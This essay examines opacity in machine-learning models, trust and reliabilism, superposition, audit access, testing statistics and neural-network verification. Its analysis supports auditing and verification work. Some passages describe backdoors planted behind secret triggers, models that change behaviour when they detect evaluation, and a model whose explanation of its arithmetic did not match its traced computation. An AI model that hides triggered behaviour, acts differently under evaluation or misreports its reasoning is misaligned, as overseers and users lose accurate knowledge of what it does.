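# Opacity in Machine-Learning Models: Trust, Accidental Harm and Deliberate Abuse

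## What makes a learned model opaque

In machine learning, engineers start with a program that contains many adjustable numbers, run it on examples, and change the numbers until its answers improve. The behaviour of the finished program, called a learned model, comes from those numbers, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. Learned models translate text, read medical scans, screen job applicants, write software and hold conversations, but the people who build them often cannot explain how they do it.

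A model is opaque when someone who must judge it cannot find out why it behaves as it does. A patient, a hospital's buyer and the model's own engineer can face different obstacles with the same system, and Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, sorts cases on this basis. Under "shallow" opacity, the people whom a system affects do not know what it does. Under "standard black box" opacity, the analysts do not know either, and under "deep" opacity they could not possibly know. The practical questions are when to depend on a model whose behaviour nobody can explain, and what it can contain unnoticed, whether by accident or because somebody put it there.

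### How training sets the weights

Most current models are neural networks, which Stein and Raidl (2026) describe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* as long chains of small units. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple threshold function. Training adjusts these weights, which engineers also call parameters. Engineers choose the layout of the network and a loss function, a formula for how far the model's answers are from the right ones. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction.

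A model with a single weight can illustrate the whole training process. Suppose the model multiplies its input by *w*, that *w* starts at 1, and that the one training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The model outputs 2. The loss, measured as squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16, and its slope with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* will lower the loss. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from *w* raises it to 1.8. The model then outputs 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step raises *w* to 2.28, and later steps bring it closer to 3, a value that nobody typed in.

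Anyone can read the rule off that model, since all it does is multiply by three. Large models have billions or trillions of weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, then in later rounds reward answers that people prefer or that a checker can mark as correct. People write the training code, the data filters, the loss and the settings, but none of these specifies what the model should do with a particular sentence. Engineers also usually judge the trained model only by its results, so nobody has to understand its rule at any point. As Stein and Raidl describe it, engineers try the model on examples that it did not see in training, keep it if it does well, and otherwise change the settings and start again.

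Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Stein and Raidl argue that even a full record of the training run would not make a model transparent. Besides the opacity of the finished model, they identify "learning opacity", which means that researchers do not understand how the weights evolve during training, even when they can watch every update. The outcome depends on the weights' starting values, which are usually random. Each update changes the conditions for the next one, and the choice of training data affects the whole course of training. Because a network could not learn in the same way without these properties, Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their argument relies on an analogy with complex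 systems in natural science. It gives a reason to expect the difficulty to last, but it does not rule out a less detailed account of a finished model that would be good enough for a given purpose.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and a mismatch with human reasoning

The most widely used classification of the causes of opacity comes from Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'*, which names three. First, companies and states keep their systems secret. Second, most people lack the technical training to read code or a statistical model. Third, machine learning computes in a very large number of dimensions, which does not match the way people reason. A person can follow an argument that weighs a handful of named factors, but a model may combine thousands of factors that need not have names. Burrell illustrates this with a small network that reads handwritten digits without dividing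 the task into steps a person would choose, such as looking for a loop or a horizontal bar.

Some models are opaque only because their owners keep them secret, and publication would make them open to review. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that predicts about as well as untrained volunteers, and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if its owner did not keep it a trade secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including intellectual property and security, but adds that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed training data.

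Training can reduce the opacity that comes from a lack of expertise. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about soldiers, follows Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as to systems, since a system can be understandable in principle and still be opaque to the people who have to work with it. A course can bring a soldier's understanding of a system up to the engineer's, but it cannot teach what the engineer does not understand.

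Only research can help with the mismatch, and so far it has helped in part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concludes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that the available techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

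A large commercial language model usually has all three kinds of opacity on Burrell's list, so a supplier can easily blame complexity when the real obstacle is a trade secret. Rost adds that some recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so outsiders learn less than it seems even from honestly published test results. Rost, who was the sole rater of six governance arrangements, hypothesises more broadly that disclosure becomes less effective as systems outgrow their overseers.

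### Why one neuron rarely stands for one concept

The mismatch would be much milder if each neuron stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an image classifier in which one neuron would fire only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Some neurons in image models come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

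Superposition is the leading explanation. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets a direction in the space of neuron values, instead of a neuron to itself. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand, three concepts in two dimensions. Two neurons give two numbers, so the state of the layer is a point on a flat sheet. Each concept gets an arrow of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

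*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−½, √3/2), *w*₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The network stores several concepts at once by adding their arrows. It reads one back by multiplying the state by that concept's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. If only the first concept is active, the state is (1, 0). Reading the first concept correctly gives 1. Reading the second gives 1 × (−½) + 0 × (√3/2) = −0.5, and reading the third also gives −0.5, though both should give 0. The error is the cosine of 120 degrees, the angle between the arrows. It arises because a flat sheet has room for only two arrows at right angles, and the network is storing three.

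A network can often remove this error. Many use a threshold function called a ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the readings 1, −0.5, −0.5 become 1, 0, 0. When the first two concepts are active together, however, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half its strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the state is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart. The scheme therefore suits concepts that seldom occur together. If each occurred independently in one input in a hundred, two or more would coincide in about three inputs in ten thousand.

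An inspector who watches the neurons one at a time, without knowing the arrows, sees the first take the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three concepts and the second take 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Neither neuron corresponds to a single concept, although the layer as a whole distinguishes the three when only one is present at a time.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements. They gave a network two dimensions for five concepts of differing importance. When all the concepts were common, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

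Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to large models. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can look mixed for other reasons. Two concepts may lie at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both even though the concepts don't overlap. Random starting weights can also assign several concepts to one neuron when there was space for each to have its own. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model. Whatever the cause, neurons are the wrong unit for an inspector to read, and the directions have to be recovered by other means, such as sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to split a model's internal signals into many rarely active parts.

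### Access, transparency and trust

What a person can find out about a model also depends on the access its owner gives them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and reading outputs, nothing more |
| Grey-box | Seeing some internal values as well, such as the probabilities behind an output |
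| White-box | Reading all the weights and internal signals, and retraining the model |
| Outside-the-box | Studying how the developer made it: data, code, documentation, internal test results |

Ordinary customers have black-box access, and Casper and colleagues found that most outside auditors of the leading systems had the same up to early 2024. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, so a person may have every weight and still not know what the model learned from. The same paper argues that black-box access is the indispensable minimum, because it yields evidence about the system that people will use. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that black-box access is useful, but they argue that it is not enough.

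*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) defines transparency, the opposite of opacity, as both the understandability of a system and the provision of information that explains its decisions. A system can have one without the other. Disclosure is what a developer publishes about a model's data, training, testing and use. A company can release all of a model's weights without describing the data, or publish a long description of a model that outsiders may not inspect.

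Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings in terms that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart and work out what each component does, or they can start from a concept and look for components that correspond to it. Both approaches assume that there is something intelligible to find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls this a belief that guides the field and cites a number of mechanisms in large models that support it. An explanation method is a more modest procedure that produces an account of why a trained model gave a certain output, though the account may be incorrect.

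Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are easy to confuse. Trust is a person's confidence that a system will do what they need. Reliance is acting on a model's output, whether or not one trusts it. A clerk who doubts a fraud detector but must block every payment it flags relies on it without trusting it. Trustworthiness is a system's actual fitness to be relied on for a stated task, so a model may be trustworthy for sorting letters but not for setting doses. Kowald and colleagues use "trustworthy" more broadly, with fairness, privacy and accountability among their six requirements. Philosophers disagree over whether trust requires understanding.

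### Four openings for harm

Opacity plays a part in a harmful use of AI when the harm depends on someone being unable to see what a model is doing, or why. Many harmful uses don't depend on this. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing letters exploits its skill, and would do just as well if everyone understood its weights. Opacity creates four main opportunities for harm.

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Shortcuts arise by accident. Two rules that give identical answers on the training examples have identical loss, so the loss does not steer gradient descent towards the one the engineers intended. Test examples often come from the same source and contain the same pattern, so the model passes and the shortcut goes unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that language models can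 use shortcuts to pick the right option in multiple-choice tests, which inflates their scores. A careful reader could spot the faulty condition in a hand-written program, but a learned model has no line of code where the shortcut is written.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that appears only in the presence of a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase. Whoever plants it needs some control over the training data or the weights. The model's opacity hides the backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger sees only normal behaviour. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors. They also warn that developers who know the tests in advance can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The remedy is an audit, a systematic search for hidden behaviour by someone who did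 not put it there. Hidden behaviour is any tendency, planted or accidental, that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. An auditor who finds one may be unable to tell whether it was planted, because the weights do not show what anyone intended. A more ambitious approach is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set.

**An unannounced change by the supplier.** Suppliers retrain models after release and change the systems around them. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models of different sizes with content processing and web access, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A customer with black-box access may keep relying on a system that is no longer the one they tested. The supplier may knowingly make a change at the customer's expense, perhaps to save money, or may cause damage that nobody wanted.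 The same report describes an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely moved. A supplier who made this change in good faith and checked it against the usual benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

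Explanations of a model's behaviour can also mislead, by accident or by design. Anthropic's researchers traced how one of their models adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths, one that roughly estimates the sum and another that determines its last digit. When a user asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers guess that it learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic separately. Their own account comes from a tool that they say may introduce artefacts, though the two descriptions differ widely. No one intended this mismatch, but a lender could create a similar one on purpose by pairing a model that uses an applicant's ethnicity with an explanation method that mentions only income. The applicant would have no way to tell, because they would see only the decision and the stated reason.

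## The argument over whether trust requires understanding

Many people hold that nobody should trust a model without understanding how it works. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person may trust a model's output only with good reason to think it correct.
2. Only someone who understands how the model reaches its outputs can have such a reason.
3. Nobody understands how an opaque model reaches its outputs.
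4. So nobody may trust an opaque model.

Few people dispute that trust needs a good reason, although trusting a cancer diagnosis requires a better one than trusting a film recommendation. An opaque model is, almost by definition, one that nobody understands, but some critics reply that people should then use a different kind of model. Most of the dispute is over whether only understanding can provide a good reason for trust.

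### Relying on a good record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reject that claim. They discuss computer simulations, such as models of climate or epidemics, and use the philosopher Paul Humphreys' definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant steps. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, but a simulation has too many steps for anyone to check. If justified belief required checking them all, scientists would have to give up simulation results.

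Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. A single success does not establish reliability. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. An unreliable machine can make a good cup by luck, but a reliable one will probably make another good cup tomorrow.

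Goldman does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods by which they judged a simulation reliable. They describe four sources of such reasons:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis asks whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one of which followed individual people, closely agreed on when it would peak, though they differed by 5 to 10 per cent on how many people it would affect.
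- The techniques used may have a history of successes and failures.
- Experts can judge the assumptions and the results, but their judgment is weak evidence by itself.

Durán later extended the account from simulations to algorithms more broadly, but learned models have less of this support. Verification compares a program with equations that somebody wrote down, and a network trained to spot tumours has no such equations. Agreement between two networks is also weaker evidence if both trained on the same data, because they may have learned the same shortcut. Trust in learned models therefore has to depend mostly on validation and past performance.

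Even for a reliabilist, a high accuracy score is not enough to justify trusting a model. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy. Its designers had built in no theory of what leads people to crime, and the score showed only that facial traits in the training photographs matched those in the test photographs. Durán concludes that the score gave no good ground for calling the network reliable. On his view, a user need not understand a model's internal workings but must know a good deal about how it achieved its past results.

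Defenders of opaque models in medicine often compare them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although researchers are still unsure why it works. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting confident explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and only clinical trials showed that they were wrong. A client can reasonably ask a structural engineer to explain a bridge, because engineers have a good theory of loads. Where people know few of the causes, as in much of medicine, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible theory.

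The comparison with drugs supports trusting opaque models only if they pass tests as demanding as a drug trial, on the task people will use them for. One neural network, trained on hospital records, rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the scores to decide who did not need intensive care would have put those patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. A trial that used the neural network's scores to decide treatment might also have exposed the problem, but it would have done so by harming patients.

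### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about matters such as parole or medical treatment call for interpretable models, whose designers restrict their form so that people can follow them. When the data are in a table of named factors, this often means using only a few of them, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

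Rudin does not accept an explanation method as a substitute for an interpretable model. Such a method often builds a second, simpler model to imitate the first. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original in only 90 per cent of cases, it misrepresents the original in the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which those are. Even when the two models agree, they may use different factors. For example, if a model predicts reoffending using only age and criminal record, an imitation could match it well by using race, which is correlated with both in the data.

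Rudin's most disputed claim is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The large gains came when the team could read a model, notice mistakes in the data and correct them. Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well.

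The simple model would also avoid some practical errors. If clerks independently mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. They would see the omission at once if they had three printed rules in front of them.

Rudin's critics question how far her examples reach. The examples mostly concern tables whose columns already mean something to people. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks brought major gains in image recognition, where she claims only that designers can add some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her examples also provide little evidence about language models, whose input is free text. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, find the evidence from physics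 mixed. Some particle physicists expect to lose performance when they choose an interpretable model over a neural network, but astronomers have used interpretable models to produce catalogues of star clusters about as good as the existing ones. Doboszewski and Elder add that making an interpretable model as accurate as an opaque one takes a lot of specialist work.

If an opaque model is more accurate, refusing to use it harms the patients whose disease the simpler model misses. According to the trade publication HealthExec, Boris Babic and colleagues distinguish interpretable from explainable models much as Rudin does. They also point out that when a simpler model supplies the explanation, the opaque model still makes the decision, but they see good reason for this because the opaque model is typically the most accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even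 an approximate explanation can improve a doctor's working understanding of a system and make doctor and system more accurate together. Only experiments can show whether it does, because the result depends on how people behave when they see explanations.

Rudin's argument is most convincing as a claim about the burden of proof. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. A supplier who hasn't tried doesn't know how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose, and so can't use that loss to justify an opaque one. If a serious attempt shows that the interpretable model is far less accurate, her examples give much less reason to reject the opaque model.

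### Whether people face an easier standard

Judges, recruiters and doctors often make decisions without explaining them, and any reasons they give afterwards may not be their actual reasons. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) therefore worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces their case to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from it.

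Hill rejects the argument, and the second premise does look weak. If judges and models are equally opaque, that could be a reason to worry about both. The model may also be easier to improve, since engineers can redesign a model but not a judge. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for two kinds of situation. The charge of a double standard is strongest when the model outperforms the person. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, makes this point in discussing research that warned against holding "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" to higher standards than people. The greater accuracy has to be shown separately for hiring, healthcare and punishment.

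A common defence of the double standard is that we can question people and hold them responsible. Questioning a doctor commits the doctor to a reason, which others can compare with the patient's notes and with what the doctor does in the next case, even though it may not reveal what caused the decision. A chatbot can also be questioned, but its answer may be false, as with the model that claimed to have carried the 1, and no penalty can make it more careful. Durán and a co-author review a debate over whether trust needs an "extra factor" beyond reliability, which could plausibly be answerability.

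The hospital or court that uses the model can still be answerable for it. Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can hand tasks to a machine but not responsibility. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that opening an algorithm's workings to scrutiny is not the best way to make decisions fair or contestable. Responsibility requires somebody to answer for a model, which is a weaker demand than requiring somebody to understand it. Even so, a hospital can hardly answer for a model if it has no idea when the model is likely to fail.

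The other common defence is that a model repeats its errors wherever it runs. If two doctors each independently miss a certain cancer in 5 per cent of cases, both will miss it in only 0.25 per cent, so a second opinion is useful. If both doctors instead pass on the verdict of the same model, which also misses 5 per cent, the second opinion adds nothing. The contrast with people is less sharp than this suggests, because doctors who learned from the same textbooks also share mistakes, as the history of radical mastectomy shows. A supplier can also correct a model everywhere at once, if somebody notices the error. Repetition is a good reason to test a widely used model harder and to get second opinions from elsewhere, but neither requires anyone to understand the model.

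### Where a track record stops being evidence

Durán and Formanek say that a reliable process is likely to work again only "all things being equal", and warn that a method with a long history of success may fail in a new domain. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition system that worked well until people began wearing masks in the pandemic. He recommends suspending trust in such a system until the old conditions return or its designers adapt it. But someone has to notice the change first, and a new setting on a hospital scanner may be harder to notice than masks. Nobody knows in advance which changes will matter to an opaque model, either.

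A model's good record on one kind of data may not carry over to another, as a case from cosmology shows. Researchers trained a model on about a million simulated galaxies in 2,000 simulated universes, and it learned to estimate the density of matter in a whole universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. When they gave it galaxies from a different set of simulations, it failed. Doboszewski and Elder note that the model's opacity makes it hard to tell why.

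Humphreys argued that a single grave error can be enough to withdraw trust from a system, however well it performs on average. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The rocket was lost about 37 seconds into its flight because a velocity reading exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software's storage format could hold. Engineers had written the software by hand, and the new rocket's different flight path contributed to the failure, so this is not a case of opacity in a learned model, but it shows that a clean record can give little warning of a severe failure.

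Durán replies to Humphreys by separating bad luck from systematic faults. If a system makes the same grave error twice under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic. If the error does not recur, users may keep trusting the system. This test works poorly for many learned models. A model with fixed weights and no built-in randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so all its errors recur. A reviewer also pointed out to Durán that nobody can repeat a rocket launch to see whether an error recurs. He concedes that his conditions probably do not cover every such error. The number of tests needed to rule out a rare failure is a mathematical question.

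A track record is weakest as evidence when someone is working against the user. It shows how a model did on the inputs that happened to come up, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If a fraud detector has caught 99 per cent of past frauds, a criminal who finds one kind that gets through will send only that kind, and the detector's success rate against that criminal will be zero. A million correct answers are no evidence against a backdoor if none of the inputs contained the trigger. If somebody alters the weights, the record describes a different model from the one in use. The comparison with drugs fails here, because nobody looks for the patients whom aspirin will harm, and its chemistry stays the same after the trial. Understanding how a model works would provide evidence about inputs that have not yet come up, which no record can.

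### The debate in 2026

Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can show that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings if they train it on a wide range of possibilities, keep track of biases, and first test it on questions that other methods have already answered. On new questions, they say, scientists should accept its results only if independent methods agree.

One of Doboszewski and Elder's examples is a model that learned from 1,488 asteroid trails marked by volunteers, then searched the Hubble telescope's archive for more. It reported 2,487 new trails, but astronomers confirmed only 1,701, so the catalogue is trustworthy largely because people checked it. Doboszewski and Elder also stress that a mistake in astronomy is unlikely to hurt anyone, and they see good reasons to prefer interpretable models for decisions about sentencing or probation. A review of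 the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

Wood and Rebera write about war, where checks are harder to get. By default, they would not deploy an opaque system. But they treat judgment as a resource that fatigue and overload deplete, and would let a commander consider an opaque system when she would otherwise use up the judgment she needs for her other decisions. Even then, she should first look for a predictable system or a colleague to take the load, and should limit where and for how long the opaque system operates. They also want operators to learn the signs that a system is near its limits, as a handler does with an animal.

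Such familiarity is itself a track record, and it will not prepare an operator for a rare failure or for an enemy who has found a weakness. The exception for overloaded commanders is also risky, because it allows opaque systems just when those commanders have the least attention for checking them. The astronomers could safely trust an opaque model because they had time to examine what it found.

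## What mathematics shows about testing and verifying a model

A clean test record limits how often a model can be failing, and a short calculation gives the limit. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and that a tester draws *n* inputs at random from the same source. Each test goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have made a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

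(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* random tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For a hundred tests without a failure, the rule gives 3 per cent and the exact equation gives 2.95 per cent.

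### The cost of ruling out rare failures

A supplier who wants to claim fewer than one failure in a million needs about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the supplier would then need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure. Someone also has to check each answer. At a minute per answer, 3 million answers take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A program can check the answers only if it has some other way to tell which are right.

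A model that fails once in a million uses will still fail about 10 times a day if people use it 10 million times a day. Showing that a model used this often fails less than once a day would take 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of use.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the inputs the model will receive, so the bound no longer holds if those inputs change. A million tests on near-copies of the same thousand scans provide little more evidence than a thousand tests.

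Adding more random tests barely helps against a backdoor, because random tests don't measure how a model behaves on inputs that an adversary picks. Suppose the trigger is a particular string of eight lower-case letters. There are 26⁸ such strings, about 209 billion, so 3 million random ones have roughly a 1 in 70,000 chance of including the trigger. The tester will almost certainly report a failure rate below one in a million, and the report will be correct for ordinary users. Doubling the number of tests would raise the chance of finding the trigger only to about 1 in 35,000.

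### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification tries to prove that a model has a given property for every input in a stated set, rather than testing the model on a sample of inputs. A program called a verifier attempts the proof, and it may succeed, find an input that violates the property (a counterexample), or run out of time.

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the method. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the output be

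*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁),

where ReLU, as before, turns negative numbers into 0. At most one of the two neurons can be above 0 at a time, so *y* is simply the distance between the inputs, and it never exceeds 1. The verifier's task is to prove this from the formula.

The simplest technique, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose. No input produces a *y* of 2, but the calculation allows it because it treats the neurons as if both could output 1 at once. So when a verifier fails to prove a property, the property may still be true.

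Splitting the problem into two cases repairs the proof. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so *y* is again at most 1. Every pair of inputs falls into one of these cases, so two short calculations cover infinitely many inputs.

Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases. With *n* such neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers have long used to test verifiers, has 300 neurons.

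Verifiers avoid most of these cases. A neuron needs no split if the bounds already show that its input is always positive or always negative, which happens more often when the set of inputs is small. Verifiers also use tighter bounds. Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by a straight-line function of the inputs, where interval bounds use a fixed number. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. Applying this to both neurons gives

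*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the right answer appears without any split.

Linear bounds can overestimate a model's maximum output. For example, a network could take three inputs between 0 and 1 and output the sum of the three distances between them, using a pair of neurons for each distance. The true maximum is 2, because the distances always add up to twice the gap between the largest and smallest inputs. Linear bounds allow all three distances to reach 1 at once, so they give a maximum of 3.

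Branch-and-bound closes the gap. The verifier splits on the sign of one difference, computes new bounds for each half, drops any half whose bound is now good enough, and splits only what remains. Suppose it reaches the case where *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and *x*₂ ≥ *x*₃. The first two distances are now exactly *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₃, and their sum, *x*₁ − *x*₃, is at most 1. The linear bound for the third distance is also 1, so the total is at most 2, and the verifier can drop this case without splitting on the third difference. Other cases need that third split. The whole proof takes 6 cases, although six neurons have 64 combinations of signs.

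Dropping cases early can save far more work in a bigger network. If the verifier can immediately drop one half at each of 20 splits, it finishes after 21 cases instead of about a million. If it can never drop anything early, it has to work through them all.

### Why no fast method is known

The sum of distances also shows why verification is hard in general. The three inputs can stand for the corners of a triangle and the three pairs of neurons for its sides. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, notes that the same construction works for any graph, meaning any set of points with lines between some of them. The network's largest output is then the largest number of lines that can run between two groups when the points are divided in two. Finding this number is a well-known puzzle called Max-Cut. For a triangle the answer is 2, since two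 of the corners must be in the same group.

Anyone with a fast general verifier could therefore solve Max-Cut quickly, by using it to check whether the output can exceed a given number. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Scheduling, route planning and many logic puzzles have versions in this class. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, an earlier result that Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

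NP-hardness would rule out fast verification only if P, the class of problems with fast solutions, were smaller than NP, and nobody knows whether it is. The NP-hardness result itself does not depend on any unproved assumption.

Some more precise results no longer have the support they had in the summer of 2026. Froese and colleagues studied how much time verification needs when a network has few inputs. With two inputs, the possible inputs form a flat sheet, and each neuron in a single layer of 20 switches on or off along a straight line across it. Twenty lines cut the sheet into at most 211 pieces, so a verifier can check each piece instead of all the roughly one million on/off combinations. In general, a network with *d* inputs and ℓ layers of at most *n* neurons has up to roughly *n*^((ℓ−1)*d*) pieces. Froese and colleagues proved that no method could do much better than this piece-by-piece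 search if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true.

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hypothesis is false (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, less than two months after the date on Froese and colleagues' paper, and Anthropic also posted one. A simpler refutation followed within about a month, according to Cook (2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). The lower bounds on verification time that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported. Much faster verifiers for networks with few inputs may exist, but the refutation does not supply one. It also does not show that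 P equals NP or offer a practical shortcut for every hard problem (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

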